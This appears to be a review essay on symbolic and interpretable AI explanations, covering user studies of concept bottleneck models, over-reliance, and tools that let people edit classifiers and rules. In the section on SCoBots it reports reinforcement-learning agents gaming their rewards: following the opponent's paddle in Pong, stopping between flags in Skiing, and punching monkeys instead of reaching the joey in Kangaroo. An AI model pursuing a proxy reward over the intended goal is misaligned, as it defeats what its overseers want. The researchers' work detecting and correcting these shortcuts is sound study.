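If an explanation can take more effort than it saves, shortening it should help, as long as it keeps the important details. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) define precisely which details can be removed. They use answer set programming, in which a program is a set of logical rules and a solver finds the sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy them.

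Their example is a program that determines whether a flower has a scent:

- A flower needs water if it lives in water.
- A flower needs water if it lives in mud.
- A flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves.

Suppose the program only has to deal with three flowers.

| Flower | Leaves | Habitat | Head larger than leaves? | Scent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
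| A | Spiky | Water | Yes | Yes |
| B | Spiky | Mud | No | No |
| C | Spiky | Sand | Yes | No |

All three flowers have spiky leaves, so an explanation can omit that feature (*removal*). Water and mud lead to the same conclusion, so it can combine them into one category, "water or mud" (*clustering*). Under the shorter program, a flower has a scent if it lives in water or mud and its head is larger than its leaves. This gives the right answer for all three flowers.

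More formally, let *P* be the program, χ the set of cases it has to handle, and *m* a mapping that deletes some details and merges others. The details are irrelevant if, for every case *F* in χ,

*m*(AS(*P* ∪ *F*)) = AS(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*)),

where AS gives the answer sets. In other words, solving the full problem and then simplifying the answer gives the same result as simplifying the problem first and then solving it.

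Under this definition, whether a detail is irrelevant depends on which cases the developers listed, so it may still matter in a case they left out. For example, the original program would classify a fourth flower that has no spiky leaves, lives in water and has a large head as unscented, but the shorter program would classify it as scented.

Saribatur and colleagues tested the idea online with 99 people and three sets of invented rules, about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each set, participants saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without help. They received one of four kinds of explanation: complete, with details clustered, with details removed, or with both changes.

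People classified more cases correctly when explanations clustered details than when they saw complete explanations, whether or not the clustered explanations also left details out. Removing details without clustering did not significantly improve accuracy. People answered faster when explanations were both clustered and shortened than when they were complete or only clustered. Neither change significantly affected people's confidence, although in this study they were more confident when they were right (80 out of 100, against 69 when wrong).

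The evidence for better accuracy is fairly weak. The overall test gave *p* = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so a few different answers could have made the result non-significant. Random assignment also produced very unequal groups. The paper lists 19 people with complete explanations, 19 with clustering, 15 with removal and 44 with both, a total of 97 instead of 99. The evidence for faster answers is stronger (*p* = 0.001). The paper attributes the improvement to removal, but the small group that saw removal alone wasn't significantly faster than the group with complete explanations, so the benefit may depend on combining the two changes.

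The experiment's design also favoured short explanations. The researchers worked out which details were irrelevant using all the cases in each set, including the ones participants would later classify, so nobody saw a flower for which an omitted detail mattered. A user of a deployed system eventually might see such a case, and the short explanation would contain no warning.

### Length, familiar concepts and the reader's task

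Shorter text isn't always easier to understand. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students Prolog definitions of family relations, with the name of the relation hidden, and asked seven questions about each. Defining "great-grandparent" using only "mother" and "father" takes eight rules. "Ancestor" takes four, but two of them refer back to the definition itself, because someone is your ancestor if they are the parent of one of your ancestors. Students averaged about 6.2 correct answers for great-grandparent and 4.2 for ancestor when the paper's figures for all students are combined. Tiredness may have contributed, since "ancestor" always came last, but the number of steps a reader has to keep in mind probably matters more than the number of lines.

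Adding a helper rule for "parent" shortens the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three, but this had little effect on scores. Only students who saw meaningless names and had not been asked to name the relation before answering showed any sign of benefit, and the effect was not statistically significant. A shorter definition may help mainly when readers have no familiar concept to rely on.

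Students understood definitions better when the rules used familiar concepts such as "mother" and "father" instead of "q1" and "q2". Those who recognised a hidden relation also answered more questions about it correctly. For "grandparent", students who gave the right name averaged 6.56, compared with 5.04 for those who gave a wrong one. Recognising the relation may have helped them answer, or they may have found the name by working through the rules well. Telling students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers, which suggests that a label helps only if it's right.

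People can also misread a familiar word by assuming it has its everyday meaning. The version of LTL that Greenman and colleagues taught in 2021 had an operator called "after", which meant "in the next state". In everyday English, "after" can refer to any later time, and the word misled some students. The following year the researchers renamed the operator "next_state", which readers are less likely to assume they already understand, and their data suggest that the change helped.

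The task also makes a large difference. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* by Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), 15 people predicted which action a policy would take to balance a pole on a moving cart. They did this for five situations by following a decision tree, an ordered list of rules, or a neural network with simplified weights. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to interpret. Participants who later saw the full network said they would have given up on it. The paper's results do not include how often the predictions were right.

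Older studies that Muggleton and colleagues review did measure accuracy. In one, people answered questions about a model more accurately and quickly with a decision table than with a tree or rules. In another, people were three times as accurate at describing a category when they had a set of independent rules instead of an ordered list. A plausible reason is that the tenth rule in an ordered list applies only if the first nine don't. A third study found that people understood a system better when it explained why it had acted than when it explained why it had not done something else. This result is a reason for caution about explanations that rely on such alternatives, though people who received them still performed adequately.

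People tend to do worse as the task requires more inference. In a study that Siu and colleagues cite, students learning the specification language Z were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Deciding whether every permitted behaviour is acceptable is harder still, because the reader has to search for an exception that may not exist.

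Software can do much of that searching. Hurley and colleagues propose generating behaviours that only just satisfy a specification and showing them to a person. The person would then judge one route at a time, such as the one that bumps into the red player at step 25, without having to imagine it first.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to write specifications. Users who know what a delivery robot should do, but can't express it in LTL, label example runs as acceptable or unacceptable. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it. If each label halved the candidates, 20 would be enough to choose among a million. The user never has to write a formula, but labelling can find the right one only if it is among the candidates.

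## Does an interface help people catch a system's mistakes?

Most users of an AI system have an easier job than someone approving a formal specification, because they only have to accept or reject one proposed answer at a time. Accepting a wrong answer is called *over-reliance*. A symbolic interface ought to reduce it, because a user who sees that a model has failed to detect a bird's striped chest has a reason to doubt the species it predicts.

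Users' average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an interface helps them catch mistakes. An explanation that only makes people accept more of a model's answers can raise their accuracy while they catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 80% of the time. A user who accepts a proportion *a* of its right answers and rejects a proportion *r* of its wrong ones will be correct in 0.8*a* + 0.2*r* of cases. If an explanation raises *a* from 85% to 90%, the user's accuracy rises by 4 points, and *r* would have to fall by 20 points to cancel that gain.

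### Phishing emails and sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person classified ten items, chosen so that a concept bottleneck model was right about eight and wrong about two. Participants got no feedback, and the five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus.

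One group received no support, and another saw only the model's label. A third saw the label and six concepts, such as "striped chest" for birds or "time pressure" for emails, in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't. The fourth could also click on the boxes to change them and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Emails: all | Sparrows: all | Sparrows the model got right | Sparrows the model got wrong |
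|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The paper doesn't give the three approximate figures, but they follow from the others and should be within about five points.

For emails, all three kinds of support were better than none, while for sparrows only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better. But concepts didn't significantly raise overall accuracy in either study compared with showing people the label alone. Accepting every label would have given 80% accuracy, so people who saw concepts did only two or three points better than the model alone.

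The last column of the table bears on over-reliance. People without support seem to have done best on the sparrows the model got wrong, presumably because they had no wrong label to mislead them. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the difference between no support and fixed concepts came close (*p* = .058). Concepts helped in the sparrow study mostly because people accepted more of the model's right answers.

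The email study is more encouraging. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time (*p* = .047). This is the clearest sign in either study that named concepts can reduce over-reliance. However, people with no support were about as accurate as those who saw fixed concepts, so the concepts seem only to have undone the harm of a wrong label. Editable concepts did not significantly improve accuracy on the same emails, which is odd because those participants saw the same boxes. These comparisons are noisy because each person saw only two of the model's mistakes.

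### Did editing the concepts help?

According to the paper's abstract, concept bottleneck models, "particularly their interactive component", can make people more accurate than a label alone does. For overall accuracy, only one comparison supports this claim. In the sparrow study, 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts (35%) never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the others had an accuracy of 86%, against 79% for people who saw only the label, and the difference was just significant (*p* = .049). With everyone included, the difference was not significant (*p* = .637). Even after the exclusion, people who edited concepts did not do significantly better than people with fixed concepts.

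This result may reflect self-selection. People who click on boxes are probably more careful in general, and the researchers couldn't exclude equally passive people from the label-only group because that group had nothing to click on. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because excluding the 36% of participants who never edited in the email study did not produce a comparable improvement.

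The supplement's figures weaken that reply. They compare the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts to the odds with no support. Excluding the people who never edited raised this ratio from 1.65 to 2.04 (24%) in the email study and from 1.98 to 2.69 (36%) in the sparrow study. Being careful may also matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails, which would account for some of the gap.

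Better evidence from Bogani and colleagues is that people in the sparrow study were right about 88% of the birds for which they edited a concept and 79% of the others. The difference remained in an analysis that included only people who had edited at least once and allowed for some being more accurate than others, so general carefulness can't easily explain it. But someone who looks closely enough at a bird to notice its striped chest might have identified it without editing anything. In the email study, accuracy was about the same with editing as without (82% against 83%).

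The researchers conclude that people benefit when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and users actively edit them. But editing may have done nothing for emails simply because it could barely improve the model's accuracy. According to the supplement, the model was right on 92.3% of the full set of test emails using its own concept values and 93% using the recorded ones, so perfect editing would have gained less than one percentage point. For sparrows, it would have raised the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. The two studies therefore differed in how much editing could achieve, as well as in how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were.

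### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested similar models on people with relevant expertise in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors, all consultants or trainees in dermatology, each decided whether ten images showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model classified 70% of these images correctly. All the doctors could edit its concepts, and half also saw saliency maps.

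In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's hand, described the cards. Half the players used a model that chose the best move 98.9% of the time in tests. The others used a deliberately weakened version that did so 81.3% of the time. Within each half, some players saw only the recommended move, some also saw concepts, and some could edit the concepts, with or without saliency maps.

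Blackjack players were more accurate when they could see concepts. When they used the better model, their accuracy was 91.0% with concepts and 84.6% without them. When they used the weaker model, it was 81.4% with concepts and 78.1% without them. The combined result was significant in a one-tailed test (*p* = .042), which counts only a change in the expected direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about .08, and each group had just 13 people, so this is modest evidence.

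Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, 23 did. They were not significantly more accurate than the other players, although editing may have helped with the weaker model. Among players without saliency maps, those who edited the weaker model's concepts scored 84.3%, compared with 75.7% for those who could edit them but didn't. With the better model, the players who edited did slightly worse.

Players chose the model's move 86.7% of the time when they had edited a concept and 77.1% of the time when they hadn't. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust, and warn that editing can make players trust the model too much. But the 86.7% includes agreement with any move the model recommended, before or after the edits. Agreement with the move recommended before the edits was 76.7%, almost the same as when players edited nothing. A player who wanted another card could have changed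 concepts until the model recommended taking one, and this would have counted as agreement.

The doctors showed a different pattern. When they edited no concepts, they agreed with the model on 82% of images, though it was right on only 70%, which suggests they relied on it too much. When they did edit, they agreed with its original diagnosis on only 66%. Furby and colleagues think editing helped the doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy, but the doctors may have edited concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis. Those who edited were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, and a study of 12 people was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

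### Why people gain less than scripts do

Simulations give much more favorable results. Shi and colleagues and Cagliyan and colleagues both present scripted edits as "human intervention". The script used by Cagliyan and colleagues raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the hardest image classes.

In Bogani and colleagues' studies, participants left most of the wrong values alone, changing 22% of them for emails and 33% for sparrows. They also changed 9% of the right values for emails and 5% for sparrows. Because most values are right, changes to right values can outnumber changes to wrong ones. If one of an email's six concepts is wrong, these rates imply an average of 0.22 changes to the wrong value and 0.45 to the five right ones. A script that uses correct labels never changes a right value.

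Some of those apparent errors were disagreements. When two of the researchers independently judged the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the values for the sparrow images but only 74% for the emails. People can check whether a bird has a white throat, but they may reasonably differ about whether an email has an "operational tone". A simulation hides such disagreements because it treats one set of labels as the truth.

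People also edit concepts to see how the model responds. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as an attempt to correct an error if the person changed a concept once and moved it close to "present" or "absent". They counted the rest as adjustments, such as trying intermediate values or changing the same concept repeatedly. By this definition, 45 of the doctors' 93 edits and 160 of the Blackjack players' 243 were adjustments. Someone who switches a concept on and off to see whether the diagnosis changes may learn something about the model without correcting an error.

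Even accurate edits often failed to improve the model's answer. The doctors' edits, and those of players with the weaker Blackjack model, generally made the concept values more accurate. But only 14 of the doctors' edits and 29 of all the players' edits changed what the model recommended, and only the weaker Blackjack model's recommendations improved. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and models give weight to different concepts. A doctor may correct the feature that matters most in a clinic, while the model's answer depends mainly on another. Verghese and colleagues showed that partial corrections can also do harm.

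In Blackjack, the disagreement may have been about the predictor that turns concepts into a move, rather than about the concepts themselves. If the model correctly identifies a player's hand total as 16 and its move is to take another card, a player who would stand has no wrong concept to correct. The interface offered no way to change the predictor.

An interface's controls can also prevent people from making corrections that a script can make. In Bogani and colleagues' interface, a blue box could mean that the model had detected a concept strongly or barely at all. A click replaced the model's value with the opposite extreme, and a second click restored the original. If the model had correctly but weakly detected a striped chest, a user had no way to confirm it, whereas a script would have set the value to its maximum. The researchers had to warn participants that the same combination of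 boxes could lead to different labels. A user who agreed with every box but not with the label had no useful correction to make.

Finally, the simulated ceiling for the sparrows is too high. As in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, each bird's "correct" concept values are those of its species, and the researchers chose six concepts on which the two species differ. Entering the correct values therefore gives the system the answer, which explains the perfect score.

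People's edits can work well when people know more than the labels record. Few people know much about sparrows' eyebrow markings, but users are the best authority on what they want to read. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier recommender system that let users edit the concepts representing their interests. These edits improved the accuracy of its recommendations by 20% to 47%.

### When seeing the workings hides a mistake

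*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model that people can read in full avoids these problems. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only the model's prediction. Others also saw the formula behind it, which in the simplest version used just the floor area and the number of bathrooms. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation differed.

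People who saw the simple formula understood it and were better at guessing what the model would predict. The explanation was also perfectly faithful, because the formula was the model. But these people didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw a more complicated model as a black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates.

More surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected its prices for apartments with strange layouts less than people who didn't see it. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one with a single bathroom. Anyone who thinks about such an apartment can tell that the price is too high.

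Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. Two further experiments support this, though neither proves it. In one, people estimated the prices of all the apartments before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the other, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again did worse than those who didn't. With the warning, both groups corrected the price more, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

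These results suggest three simple improvements to an interface. Users could make their own judgement first, the system could flag unusual cases, and it could hide the details until someone asks for them. The experiments tested versions of the first two but not the third. They also covered only one kind of task, and the participants were members of the public. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

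The formula did help the researchers find the mistake. They read the coefficients, realised that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments around that. So a readable model can be very useful to someone who studies it in advance to work out where it will fail, even if it doesn't help someone who has one apartment to price and a screen full of numbers. Tests of symbolic interfaces mostly involve the second kind of user.

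### Do symbols do better than other explanations?

In the wider research on explainable AI, explanations add little to the accuracy of people who already see the system's answer. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who received an AI system's answer with an explanation were more accurate than they were with no help by about half a standard deviation, but the improvement over receiving the answer alone was only 0.09 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 15 percentage points, the explanation adds a little over one point.

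Even this estimate may be too high, because the average gain was only 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag also compared three types of explanation: showing which inputs mattered, giving similar examples, and describing what would have changed the answer. None was reliably better. The analysis has no separate category for named concepts, and it measures accuracy rather than over-reliance, so we can't tell from it whether symbols have a special advantage.

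Experiments that separate right advice from wrong advice suggest that explanations mainly change how often people comply. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested a system that combines several kinds of input, such as text and images. Participants saw its overall advice, either alone or with separate advice from each kind of input, explanations, or both. The share of cases in which they rightly followed or rightly rejected the advice rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. The additions changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Following it more often raised the share because participants rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

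Explanations in ordinary sentences can discourage people from challenging a system's mistakes. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which recommendations without explanations improved people's decisions. Adding a written explanation made people comply more often without improving their decisions further, and made them less likely to challenge the system when it was wrong. The false-trust results for language models suggest the same risk. Sentences are symbols that nearly everyone can read, so making an interface readable isn't enough to help people catch mistakes.

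The work it takes to check an explanation may matter more. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* reports that Vasconcelos and colleagues found people engage more with explanations when they are easier to understand or when more is at stake. Vasconcelos adds that few existing techniques produce explanations that take much less work to verify than the task itself. A busy user has little reason to check an explanation if doing so takes as long as solving the problem.

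Named concepts could make a system's mistakes easier to catch than saliency maps do. Someone who can't tell two sparrows apart can still check "striped chest: not detected" against the photograph, but a saliency map gives them no such statement to check. The evidence is thin, though. In Sreedharan and colleagues' study, Sokoban players did better with concepts than with saliency maps, but they had no AI system to check. In Furby and colleagues' study, the half of the doctors who saw saliency maps as well as concepts were right more often than the other half (81.7% against 75.0%), but the difference was not significant. None of these studies directly tests whether concepts help people catch a system's mistakes better than another kind of explanation does.

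Easy checking can also lead people to reject correct answers, because a model may name the right species despite getting a concept wrong. Bogani and colleagues looked at sparrows that their model had labelled correctly. People who could not edit the concepts tended to reject the right label more often as more concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The two patterns differed significantly (*p* = .042), but neither trend was significant on its own. If the effect is real, a wrong concept is a poor signal that the final answer is wrong, and letting people correct the concept may stop them from rejecting a correct answer.

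## Can people use an interface to correct what a system has learned?

When a doctor overwrites a concept value, the correction applies only to that patient. If the model makes the same mistake the next day, someone has to notice it and correct it again. Changing the rule behind the mistake would fix it for all patients, but a bad change could also affect all of them.

The knee model with invented weights illustrates both possibilities. Suppose the radiologist decides that calcification is irrelevant and changes its weight from 1 to 0. The probability of severe arthritis then drops from 62% to 38% for every patient with narrowing and calcification but no spur. If she is right, the change improves the predictions for all these patients, including those whose X-rays nobody would have checked, but if she is wrong, it makes all those predictions worse and nobody may notice.

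An edit affects accuracy only through the decisions it changes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and an edit changes 100 of its next 1,000 decisions. If 70 of those 100 would otherwise have been wrong, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If only 30 would have been wrong, it falls by 4 points. The person making the edit has usually seen just a few such cases.

### A shortcut in Pong

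Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that people can correct at the level of rules and concepts. They call them SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents. Each decision passes through three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size.
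2. A set of functions chosen by people calculates relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector picks a move using these values. During training it is a small neural network, which VIPER then converts into a decision tree.

The detector in the main experiments read the objects from the game's memory almost perfectly, so grounding was not a problem.

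In *Pong*, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. When the researchers inspected the SCoBot's tree, they found that it chose moves using the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between their vertical positions was above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

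The researchers then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the score of an ordinary deep agent, which chose its moves directly from the pixels. Heat maps for deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, which seemed reasonable for a good player. Because the SCoBot was readable, the researchers had found a weakness in the deep agent that the heat maps had not revealed.

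A screen with no opponent is unlike anything the deep agent saw in training, so the agent's collapse doesn't prove that it had been following the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They report that the results from both versions cast doubt on the heat maps.

To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent. This agent could not follow the opponent's paddle because its action selector received no information about the opponent. The agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. It scored an average of 17.5 in ordinary *Pong*, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBot that could use the opponent's position and −20.7 for random play, so the correction did not reduce performance. Agents that got an extra reward for keeping their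 paddle level with the ball also stopped relying on the opponent.

The two scores in ordinary *Pong* are too close to have revealed the fault or confirmed the repair. The researchers needed a version of the game in which following the paddle and following the ball lead to different results.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised a similar possibility. Its agents, trained on a custom version of *Pong*, seemed to find better strategies when the opponent always tracked the ball. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues added a readable policy, a direct test and a repair.

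The people who found and fixed the fault had built the system. They knew how *Pong* works, and they could modify the game and retrain the agent. The study doesn't show that an ordinary player could have done the same with the tree.

Even these experts sometimes made the agent perform worse. In *Boxing*, the score fell from 97 to 69 after they removed the objects' previous positions and speeds, which they considered unimportant. Without these, the agent may have found it hard to judge how its opponent was moving. In *Skiing*, they added a reward to encourage the agent to pass between pairs of flags, but it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed solved this, and the final agent scored −6,530, compared with about −23,000 without guidance and −4,336 for a human.

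Rewards expressed in named concepts also let the researchers correct an agent's goal. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. When the researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, the agent completed the level.

### Telling a classifier which words matter

Researchers had already given ordinary users a simpler kind of control. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) proposed that a system should explain its predictions to users, who could then explain corrections back to it. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested this with EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email application and sorts messages about hockey and baseball.

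EluciDebug shows the words it uses, with bars for how strongly each word points to each topic. Users can add words, remove them, or drag the bars up and down. The program estimates the probability of a word *w* in a topic *c* as

(*p*<sub>wc</sub> + *F*<sub>wc</sub>) / (sum of *p* + sum of *F* over all the words for that topic).

Here *F*<sub>wc</sub> is the number of times the word appears in messages the user has filed under the topic. The number *p*<sub>wc</sub> is normally 1, as if the word had appeared one extra time, and the user can change it by dragging a bar.

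Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear a total of 30 times in each folder. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, appears twice under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is 3/40 for hockey and 1/40 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey by 3. If the user raises *p* for "Stanley" under hockey from 1 to 5, the word's probability for hockey becomes 7/44, and each "Stanley" multiplies the odds by about 6.4.

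The study had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that gave no explanations and only let them label messages. Everyone started with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Accuracy in the table is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the program finds most of the messages on a topic and includes few that don't belong.

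| Average per participant | Could edit words and label messages | Could only label messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Changes to words | 61 | – |
| Accuracy of the classifier they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy using their labels and every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit the words EluciDebug's classifier used built a better classifier with fewer actions, and understood it better, than people who could only label messages. But EluciDebug selected only ten words automatically, which put the label-only group at a disadvantage because they couldn't add more. When Kulesza and colleagues later let the classifier use every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group had the better classifiers.

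That second comparison ignored the word edits, so it was between 182 labels and 47. The editing group's 47 labels alone gave an accuracy of 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 the group had reached with the edits included. Much of the benefit of editing may therefore have come from overcoming the ten-word limit.

Word edits are more useful when examples are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues describe an engineer who wants a coworker's messages about hockey to go into a sports folder. She can name the relevant words immediately, but the hockey season may be over before she has enough messages to train the program.

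The paper also warns that user feedback can make predictions worse, which is why EluciDebug has unlimited undo. A riskier feature rescales a user's earlier word adjustments when the user labels more messages, so that the new data doesn't weaken those adjustments. This respects the user's wishes, but it also preserves mistaken adjustments that the data would otherwise have gradually outweighed.

### Rewriting the rules

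Word weights don't let a user express a condition like "high blood pressure matters only in older patients". Rules do. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, built a system called CoExplain, which lets people rewrite a decision tree and then converts it back into a neural network. It supports three activities:

- *Reading*: The system trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. In the study, the trees agreed with the networks on about 97% of cases.
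- *Writing*: The user adds, removes or changes conditions in the tree, and the system builds a network with the same structure.
- *Enhancing*: If asked, the system trains that network on data, extracts a new tree and displays it beside the user's. The user can accept all of the changes, some of them or none.

During the conversion, each condition becomes a pair of units in the network, one for "true" and one for "false". Two conditions on the same branch combine as

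*p* AND *q* = max(0, *p* + *q* − 1),

and branches that lead to the same answer combine as

*p*<sub>1</sub> OR *p*<sub>2</sub> OR … = min(1, *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + …).

Suppose a rule predicts a high price for houses with a grade of at least 8 and at least 2,000 square feet of living area. The first formula gives 1 if both conditions are true and 0 if only one is. But the system replaces the sharp switch at each threshold with a smooth curve so that the network can be trained. A house just above both thresholds might then get 0.6 for each condition and only 0.2 for the combination. The smooth version can therefore depart from the user's rule near a threshold, although Chen and colleagues call the conversion exact.

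Users control how far the enhancement goes. In the cautious mode, training changes only the thresholds, and users can lock any they want to keep. In the bolder mode, it can also add, remove and rearrange conditions. Training then minimises

*L*<sub>data</sub> + λ<sub>b</sub>*L*<sub>behaviour</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub>*L*<sub>topology</sub>.

The first term measures errors on the training data. The second measures how much the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. The third is meant to keep the two trees similar in structure, and is based on the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. Two sliders set the weights λ<sub>b</sub> and λ<sub>t</sub>.

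### What people do with editable rules

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues observed 14 people at a university writing rules by hand to predict income, house prices and heart disease. Each person received a guideline rule for every task and could see the accuracy of their own rules. The guideline rules were more accurate, but most people preferred rules that made sense to them. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The instructions may have contributed to this preference, since the researchers asked for rules that participants understood and agreed with.

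Participants were less confident about numbers. They wanted to know what blood pressure is normal, or at what age income tends to rise. Many edited their rules repeatedly without reaching an accuracy they were happy with, and one gave up on her original rules after four rounds.

The main study compared three versions of the interface. Fifteen people could only read a tree that explained the AI, 14 could write rules without help, and 14 could write rules and ask for enhancements. The 14 who wrote rules without help appear to be the same people as in the preliminary study, so the two sets of results are not independent.

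To make the participants and the AI disagree, the researchers split the income and heart disease data by gender, and the house data by whether the house was more than 50 years old. The AI learned from one part of each dataset, and the participants' guideline rule came from the other.

| Average result | Read only | Edit without help | Edit with CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the AI's part of the data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
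| Accuracy on the guideline part | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Changes needed to match the guideline tree | 13.7 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Unaided editing raised accuracy on the guideline data by about 22 points and lowered it on the AI's data by about 19. The gain is less certain than the loss because it varied considerably between tasks, and the interface's overall effect on accuracy with the guideline data was not statistically significant.

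Whether these edits improved the system depends on which part of the data is more like the cases it will face. Chen and colleagues treat the guideline data as what users want the AI to match. But in their appendix, they compare it to partial textbook knowledge that people can't apply directly in practice, and treat the AI's data as representing the real world. If the AI's data does represent the real world, people who edited without help made the AI much worse at its real job. These people also started with the guideline rule, so good results on the guideline data partly reflect how closely they followed it.

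CoExplain's enhancements recovered about half of the accuracy lost on the AI's data and halved the editing time. In one logged session on the income task, the participant's first rules were 66.0% accurate on the training data, and the system's suggestions raised this to 71.8%. The participant accepted them and made more edits, which lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Further suggestions eventually raised it to 73.8%. Training accuracy favours the system's suggestions because the system optimises for it, but the participant's own edits did not raise it in this case.

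People accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, perhaps because the suggestions were good or because people were deferring to the system. On the house-price task, the participant in the log said that CoExplain kept rejecting the age of the house and that it might be best to follow the AI. An editable explanation can therefore change the user's mind as well as the model's behaviour, and we can't tell from a high acceptance rate whether users were right to accept the edits.

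People who could edit the rules also predicted the AI's answers more accurately than people who could only read them. With the rules in view, the editors were right in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and version, compared with 62% to 77% for the readers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to people remembering material better when they produce it themselves. That may be part of the reason, but the editors were predicting a system that now followed their own rules, while the readers had to learn rules that sometimes contradicted the guideline. The comparison doesn't show that editing helps people understand a system whose rules someone else wrote.

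Editing rules may take much less work than labelling examples. For heart disease, Chen and colleagues estimate that someone would need about 16 minutes to label the 148 cases required to match what CoExplain users achieved in under four minutes. The guideline tree supplied the labels in this simulation, so the comparison shows how quickly each method makes the AI agree with that tree, whether or not the tree is right.

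### Reprogramming a teammate

People sometimes want to change a system's behaviour because it doesn't suit how they want to work, even if it isn't making mistakes by its own standards. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, give an example from Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soups. Passing ingredients across a counter was the better plan, but the person had no way to tell their partner, a published AI agent, about it. When the person tried it, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored 0. When the person worked separately, as the agent expected, the team scored 40.

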